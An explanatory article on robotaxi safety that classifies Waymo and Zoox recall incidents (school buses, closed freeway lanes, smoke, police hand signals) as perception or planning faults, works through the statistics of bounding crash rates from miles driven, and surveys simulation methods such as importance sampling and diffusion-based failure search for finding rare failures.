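A driving system can fail to detect something, detect it but misinterpret what it means or what it will do next, or understand the scene well enough and still plan the wrong action. In Tempe, the sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software misinterpreted her movement, and the one-second pause was a planning fault. Longer-range sensors would not have fixed either problem.

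Some later cases are easier to classify. Robotaxi companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. These reports are called recalls, but the remedy is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed in May, describes a detection failure in which a stopped car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off.

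A year later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a planning failure. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Because the car had already detected the water, detecting floodwater more reliably would not have prevented the failure.

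Most of the other recalls since late 2025 are harder to classify. The vehicle counts below come from the companies' filings, except those for November 2026, which come from a press report on the filings.

| Recall | Vehicles | Reported collisions or injuries | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | No collisions | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | None mentioned | Limits on where and when cars drive, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
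| Waymo, freeway construction (June 2026) | 3,871 | None mentioned | Software update, 16–29 June |
| Zoox, smoke (July 2026) | 105 | No injuries | Software update, 15 July |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | None | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
| Waymo, manual traffic control (November 2026) | 4,488 | One collision | Software update, completed 6 November |

### Waymo and stopped school buses

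Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

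Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released on 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

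The cars had detected the bus, since they were already stopping for it. The software then misinterpreted the situation and prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for the children. The fix changed that priority. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo told the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software. The district also asked Waymo to stop operating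 during school pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The immediate mistake was the assistant's misinterpretation, but the software had requested help with a scene it should have been able to handle, and it acted on the wrong answer. A delayed update can't explain the incident, and the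 NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents had worked. It found that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the update. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

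Most incidents came after the fix, so the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period since then includes most of a school year and the start of another. Suppose Waymo cars illegally passed ten buses a month for two months, and then four a month for nine school months. The rate would have fallen by 60%, yet 36 of the 56 incidents, or 64%, would have come after the fix. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

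The reported fleet sizes differ because they come from different dates and documents. NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened its first investigation that October. Waymo's recall two months later listed 3,067, and the new query covers 2,895, possibly because some of the original cars have left the fleet.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

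In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a closed freeway ramp and entered construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area.

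The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* quotes a passenger who said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Waymo suspended freeway rides the next day and filed a recall in June. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, a spokesperson said the company had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified regulators.

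NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This leaves open whether the cars failed at perception or planning. Waymo says that the cars in the Phoenix cases didn't recognise the ramp signs, but they may have either failed to detect the signs or misread them. In the Bay Area, the software may have missed the cones, detected them without concluding that the lane was closed, or knowingly entered the closed lane to avoid something else. The remedy addressed several of these possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving these zones a higher priority relative to other hazards, and making cars slow down when they might be in one.

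Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June. Its cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The record doesn't show whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and planned a route around it.

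California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* gives no date). Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country and filed another recall on 19 November. It said the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

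Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for this recall. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, cites a report that gives 3,871. The June filing has the same number, so the report may have repeated the old figure. The higher number is more plausible because this recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

### Police hand signals

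Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions no injuries.

An instruction to stop still applies if a lorry passes between the driver and the officer. A human driver would normally wait for the officer to reappear. The software might have lost track of the officer, tracked the officer but dropped the instruction, or kept the instruction but wrongly treated it as expired. The published account doesn't show which of these happened. If the software dropped the instruction, the fault would resemble the one in Tempe, where software discarded earlier positions that were still needed.

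### Zoox and smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. Firefighters had not yet set out cones. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it backwards, and emergency workers then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which could mean a failure of detection, planning or both. The car braked hard once it was inside, so it reacted to something, but that could have been the smoke, a fire engine or another obstacle. The software could already detect smoke to some extent, and the update improved this. Zoox also took extra measures to keep its cars away from active fires. It said a review of its records found no other event of this kind.

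Zoox had only 105 vehicles, so one event is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in a fleet of several thousand. The week before the recall, the top US auto safety official told driverless car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

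### Why a fix can fail on variants

After an incident, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the new software to check whether the car would now behave correctly. This is a sensible first test, but passing it shows only that the software handles those recordings.

Suppose a school bus scene can vary in six ways, such as the number of lanes, the direction the car is coming from, how much of the stop arm is visible, and what the other drivers do. With three possibilities for each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta could cover at most 3.4% of them. Engineers don't need to test a fix on every combination if the software handles similar scenes in the same way, as it often does. But they can't assume it does after an incident in which a small difference changed the car's behaviour.

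Different faults can also produce the same outcome. If the rule about priority vehicles causes 60% of illegal passes, a perfect fix to the rule would correct every recorded case of that fault but leave the other 40% of passes. The Austin incident in January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car passed the bus after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, which changing the order of priorities could not have corrected.

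Construction zones varied similarly between incidents. A closed ramp with a sign looks different from a lane behind a row of cones, and neither looks like a police car slowing traffic across a freeway. All three mean that a normally open road is not open now. A system that has learned each pattern separately could pass tests on the first two and still fail on the third.

Replays also can't show how other road users would respond to the new software. If the car in the recording drove past a bus but the new software keeps the car stopped, the driver behind might wait, honk or overtake, and the recording contains none of these reactions. Engineers can simulate them and search for dangerous variants, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

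Waymo reported in its school bus filing that the update passed validation but didn't describe the tests, so the evidence here doesn't show whether it tested its fixes only on known incidents. The August update shows why testing one component isn't enough. It changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, which made an old rule dangerous, even if the new predictions were better on average.

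### How these failures differ from benchmark errors

Most of these scenes contained only things found in driving datasets, such as school buses, cones, police officers and closed lanes. A detector could score well on each of them separately, but the scenes were difficult because of how they were combined. A car can often overtake a bus waiting at a bus stop, but not a school bus with its stop arm out. A gap between two cones may be the correct route through roadworks or the entrance to a closed lane.

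More labelled boxes won't necessarily help with this, because the box around a cone is the same in both cases. A test would also need to include the surrounding signs, the traffic, the previous few seconds and the correct action. When a police officer is temporarily out of sight, the current frame doesn't contain the relevant evidence.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether many cars will make the same error at once. Suppose 200 human drivers approach a closed ramp, and each has an independent 1% chance of entering it. On average two will enter, and more than ten will do so less than once in 100,000 closures. Now suppose 200 robotaxis run the same software, which handles 99% of closures correctly and fails at the rest. The average is still two cars per closure, but at one closure in a hundred, all 200 cars enter the ramp.

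Real fleets fall between these extremes, because each car approaches from a slightly different position and in different traffic. Still, seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on one day, which suggests that a fleet's errors can cluster. Treating them as seven independent failures would overstate the number of different faults and understate how many cars could fail together. Shared software also has an advantage, since Waymo could update its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers.

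Crash statistics miss most of these events. They would include the January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, which NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, but not a case where a car drove past a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars can therefore have a low rate of injury crashes, as the company says, and still be dangerous around school buses.

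Self-driving cars can cause harm without a collision. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes and the patient dies, a crash database won't record it. Nobody was hurt in the Las Vegas fire, but emergency workers had to deal with both the fire and a self-driving car that couldn't handle the scene. Cities that want to count this kind of harm need reports from their fire, ambulance and police services, including how long each vehicle delayed them.

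## How much operation without a failure shows that failures are rare?

Waymo's claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers depends on counting crashes over millions of miles. A crash count covers the whole car, including its planning and brakes, so it doesn't measure perception directly. A detector that has checked thousands of scans without missing a tumour poses the same statistical problem, which is to work out how high the true failure rate could still be.

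### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. A trial could be a mile of driving, a scan or an encounter with a stopped school bus. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

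p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a car handles 300 stopped school buses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. That many buses aren't enough to tell whether the true rate is zero or 0.9%. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 buses without a failure only about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

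Each failure raises the limit. It is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

### How many miles RAND asked for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. If one death occurred, they would have to drive about 435 million miles to show the same.

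Proving an improvement usually takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate, and suppose the cars' true rate is lower by a fraction A. If the number of deaths roughly follows a bell curve, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because the formula divides by A², small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. An improvement of 20% takes 11 billion miles, and one of 5% takes 215 billion. Injuries and crashes require far fewer miles because they are more common than deaths.

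| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rate no higher than humans', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Prove a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that the bell curve is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 11 billion figure, since about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, but it matters when the improvement is large. For cars with a 90% lower death rate, the formula gives only 70 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet that caused no deaths would need to drive 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles. Over that distance, cars with the 90% lower rate would have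 a 92% chance of causing at most one death, which is few enough to pass the test.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's test fleet then had 55 vehicles, which had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo (2026) reported that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take about half a century.

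### Waymo's crash counts to June 2026

Waymo publishes safety data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% (55) fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't yet driven far enough to show a significant difference in them.

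These two figures are enough to recover the counts. If x is the number of crashes Waymo had and E is the number expected of human drivers, then E − x = 55. The unrounded reduction is 94.8%, so x = 0.052 × E, which gives E = 58 and x = 3. The city figures also total three crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

Three is a very small count, so the bell curve doesn't work here either. It would give an interval of 3 ± 1.96 × √3, or −0.4 to 6.4 crashes. The exact method uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of k events when the average is m:

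P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

The upper limit, 8.77, is the average at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, 0.62, is the average at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The same calculation for more common crashes gives narrower intervals.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
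| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the expected numbers or in the classification of crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with a lower limit of 77%.

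A large percentage reduction in a single city can be weak evidence if few crashes were expected there. Atlanta had no serious crashes, a 100% reduction, but only about 1.9 were expected. Exactly average drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for injuries of any kind, with about seven crashes when 56 were expected.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, but rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88.

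### The Insurance Institute study and the Austin exception

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same regions.

It was hard to count the same kind of crash for robotaxis and human drivers. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to tell federal regulators about any physical contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the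 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

These judgements are subjective, but a rough check using the study's figures shows that the conclusion doesn't depend much on how the researchers read the descriptions. About 180 of the 736 crashes had some recorded police involvement, 13% more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count by 13% would change the reduction from 68% to 64%.

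Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but about 3% higher in Austin (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds this to 4%). The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.93 over that distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. With one crash fewer, Waymo's Austin rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

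Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark. The IIHS study used a different measure, but this result makes it unlikely that Austin is a real exception.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish enough mileage data. Their result for Waymo relies on the company's own mileage figures.

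### Which human drivers to compare with

The expected number of crashes depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo raises the human count to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use police reports without that correction, from a wider region that includes Oakland. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so the San Francisco reductions, 90% and 76%, are much closer than the benchmarks.

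Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace average driving, but it doesn't show that robotaxis are safer than sober, attentive drivers. If those drivers had only half as many serious crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's three would compare with 29, a 90% reduction with a lower limit of 70%. The interval would include no improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

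Human driving also changes. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A self-driving car 20% safer than human drivers in 1994 would have been more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

Another complication is that robotaxis often drive empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that injured someone across several robotaxi companies:

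| Crashes of | Share with an injury |
| --- | --- |
| Empty driverless cars | 14% |
| Occupied driverless cars | 44% |
| Human drivers | 66% |

Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in this share between driverless cars and human drivers. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car perceives or drives better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% too. Empty cars can therefore explain only part of the lower injury rate.

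### Roads and weather missing from the comparison

A clean record is evidence of how the cars perform in the conditions where they achieved it. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover the roads where its cars entered closed lanes in 2026. The five areas also get very little snow, so applying the lower rate to a snowy city would be a prediction based on other conditions.

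Even within the cities, Waymo's cars and human drivers may use a different mix of roads. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have driven more on slow roads, where crashes are less severe. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit that would settle this. Waymo also can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. That may make Waymo look worse by comparison if its cars drive a larger share of their miles late at night than human drivers do, since crash rates are higher then.

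### Software updates

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insuring self-driving cars, treats each release as a sudden change in risk. An update can change a whole fleet's behaviour within days, as the one behind Waymo's school bus violations did, whereas the behaviour of a group of human drivers changes only gradually.

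The strictest response is to count only the miles driven since the last software update. Human drivers would have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes, so a new version must drive about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without a serious crash to show that it is no worse. At 4 million miles a week, that takes three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take over a year on RAND's figures, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

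Restarting the record from zero after a software update wastes information, because most of the software usually stays the same. Insurers handle the same problem by averaging a group's own record with the records of similar groups, giving the group's own record more weight as it grows. Jang applied this method to 116 million Waymo miles in four cities. Each city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the rest went to the other cities' records. Individual software versions have even less data than cities.

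Waymo's successive reports provide a more direct check on recent software. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes over 170 million miles. Its safety data at the time put this at 35 fewer crashes, implying 3 crashes against 38 expected. By June the expected number had risen to 58, and Waymo still had three. So Waymo seems to have had no serious crashes in roughly 100 million further miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20. By the rule of three, its recent rate is below about 15% of the human rate. Police reports for some recent crashes may still be pending, but there is no sign that the cars became more dangerous overall as the software changed.

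### Miles that aren't independent

Driving a thousand miles on one street tests fewer situations than driving a thousand miles across a city. Suppose a car passes 300 stopped school buses without a failure, but always at the same ten bus stops. If the car always succeeds or always fails at a given stop, those 300 passes amount to only ten independent trials. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 for the failure rate p then gives a 95% upper limit of 26%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

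Dependence also matters when failures do occur, because they can cluster, as the Bay Area construction-lane incidents did. If Waymo's three serious crashes had all come from one cause, and every such cause produced three crashes, the sample would contain only one independent event. The exact upper limit for a count of one is 5.6 events, or about 17 crashes at three per event, so the lower limit on the reduction would fall from 85% to 71%. Nothing suggests that the three crashes were linked, and the reduction would still be large under this pessimistic assumption.

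Mileage provides weaker evidence about events that could affect the whole fleet at once, because adding cars increases the miles driven without increasing the number of such events. If a citywide power cut happens once every five years, two years of driving may include none, however many cars are on the road.

### A strong average with a dangerous exception

Looking at a single kind of scene leaves far fewer relevant crashes to count. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists where 65 were expected. These data accumulated quickly because cyclists are common in cities, but data on rarer scenes will accumulate more slowly.

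The following figures are invented, but plausible for a fleet of Waymo's size. Suppose robotaxis drive 270 million miles and meet a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles. They wrongly drive past 5% of the buses, ten times the human rate, and one in 500 of these violations seriously injures someone.

| Over 270 million miles | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped school buses met | 5,400 | 5,400 |
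| Share wrongly passed | 5% | 0.5% |
| Violations | 270 | 27 |
| Serious crashes from violations | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Serious crashes of all kinds | 3.5 | 58 |

The robotaxis have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, even though they are ten times as dangerous around school buses. There is also a 58% chance that none of the 270 violations has seriously hurt anyone, in which case the crash data would not show the problem at all.

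Finding such a problem requires counting encounters instead of miles. Showing that a car wrongly passes fewer than 0.5% of stopped school buses takes about 600 encounters without a failure. At one stopped bus every 50,000 miles, that is 30 million miles, which Waymo's cars drive in less than two months. The count can't come only from the car's own records, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus may not record the encounter. Cameras on the buses would provide an independent check.

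For a scene that occurs once every 5 million miles, the same 600 encounters would take 3 billion miles, or about 14 years at the current pace. To get an answer sooner, developers have to stage or simulate the scene.

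## How can rare failures be found before they cause harm?

Engineers stage or simulate rare scenes either to find failures whose causes they can fix or to estimate how often the system would fail in use. If one in ten simulated runs ends in a crash, they have plenty of failures to study, but they can't take 10% as the crash rate on the road, because they chose the scenes. To estimate that rate, they also need to know how much more common each scene was in the test than it is in ordinary driving.

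Ordinary simulation draws scenes at their normal frequencies, so it provides both examples of failures and an estimate of how often they occur, but slowly. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues simulated a car crossing a four-way intersection while a second car approached. When the second car came from the same road as the first, 707 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million. When it came from the opposite road, the rate was about 500 times as high. Simulating all four directions of approach took three weeks on a computer cluster.

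The simulator gave the first car the second car's position and speed with random errors added, so this experiment didn't test perception. The researchers made the errors large enough to get a workable number of failures, which means the failure rates don't apply to any real car.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing rare conditions more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to estimate the real failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails in that condition and 0 if it doesn't. Then

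failure rate = Σ F(x) × p(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ [F(x) × p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second line is the average of F(x) × p(x)/q(x) over conditions drawn from q. Engineers can therefore sample from q if they weight each failure by p(x)/q(x). If fog is 20 times as common in the test as on the road, a failure in fog counts as one-twentieth of a failure.

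Suppose a sensor's error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the error exceeds 4. The probability of failure is 0.0000317. Estimating this probability by ordinary sampling with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 3.2 million samples.

Shifting the mean of the test distribution to 4 makes half of the samples failures, and the weight p(x)/q(x) becomes e^(8 − 4x). If the first four samples are 2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 5.1, only the last two are failures, with weights of 0.000101 and 0.000004. The estimate is their sum divided by four, or 0.0000263, which is within 20% of the true value. Four samples would usually give a larger error, but about 450 reduce the typical error to 10%. Ordinary sampling needs 7,000 times as many for the same accuracy.

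### When the test misses a failure region

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when the error is below −4, which doubles the true rate to 0.0000633. With the test mean still at 4, a sample below −4 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean, so the chance of drawing one is less than one in a thousand trillion. The estimate therefore settles at 0.0000317, half the true rate. Its calculated error is still 10%, so the engineers cannot tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

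A partial remedy is to keep some ordinary sampling. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of their samples from the targeted distribution and the rest from the ordinary one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for an even split. This lets the researchers calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that holds even if the targeting was poor. The method is still slow to find the missing region, since only about one sample in 63,000 would fall below −4.

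That limit is much more cautious than the estimate. With 450 samples, an even split and 95% confidence, it can't be lower than 3.8%, about 600 times the true rate in the example. Getting it below 0.01% takes at least 170,000 samples. So a few hundred targeted runs can find failures and suggest a rate, but they are too few to certify it. In a simulated braking test, doubling the number of samples roughly halved the gap between Dietrich and colleagues' limit and the true rate. Halving the gap with ordinary sampling required roughly quadrupling the number of samples. The simulation used the exact positions of two vehicles and didn't include a perception system.

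### Three ways to search for failures

In a driving test, x is usually a sequence of errors, with several numbers for each moment, so engineers can't just shift one mean. They need a method that learns where the failures are.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses an error to add to the vehicle's information about its surroundings, and the vehicle reacts. Each choice adds the logarithm of that error's probability to the score. A run without a collision also incurs a penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. Over many runs, the program learns to cause collisions using errors that are as probable as possible.

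For normally distributed errors, the program loses z²/2 points for an error of z standard deviations. One error of 4 standard deviations loses 8 points, but four errors of 1 standard deviation lose only 2 in total. If both cause a collision, the small, persistent error should score higher. The program's main weakness is that it tends to settle on one kind of failure, because repeating a failure it has already found is a reliable way to score.

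Diffusion-based failure sampling looks for a wider variety. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use these steps:

1. Draw error sequences at their ordinary frequencies, simulate each one, and record how close the system came to failing.
2. Train a diffusion model on the sequences and these records. This is the type of network behind many image generators, and it learns to turn random noise into new examples in small steps.
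3. Ask the model for sequences that come closer to failure, and simulate them.
4. Keep the worst share of the results, such as the worst 30%, and retrain the model on all sequences at least that bad.
5. Repeat until the retained sequences are failures.

Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated lunar lander and on an F-16's system for avoiding the ground. They also tested a simpler method that repeatedly fits two bell curves to the worst runs. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 failures by ordinary simulation and counted how many had a generated failure nearby. For the lander, collecting the 1,000 failures took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

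| Method | Lander: runs that failed | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that failed | F-16: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Two bell curves | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

Adaptive stress testing alone would find many examples of the lander failing but miss most of the ways it can fail. Both vehicles received noisy readings of their own position or motion, so these experiments didn't test perception from images.

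Subset simulation replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. In the example with the threshold of 4, engineers draw 1,000 ordinary samples and keep the highest 100, which lie above about 1.28. They copy these, change the copies slightly, and accept a change only if the result stays above 1.28 and passes a random check that preserves the ordinary probabilities. Once they have 1,000 samples above 1.28, they again keep the highest 100, and so on. The thresholds rise to about 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and about 32% of the samples above 3.72 also exceed 4:

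0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.000032

This takes about 4,600 samples and gives a relative error of at least 20%. Ordinary sampling would need about 790,000 samples for the same error. Unlike the other two searches, subset simulation produces a failure rate directly. It can also miss a region, because all the surviving copies may descend from samples on one side. Delecki and colleagues note that a similar method, adaptive multilevel splitting, performs poorly when a test has many variables.

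### The commercial truck test

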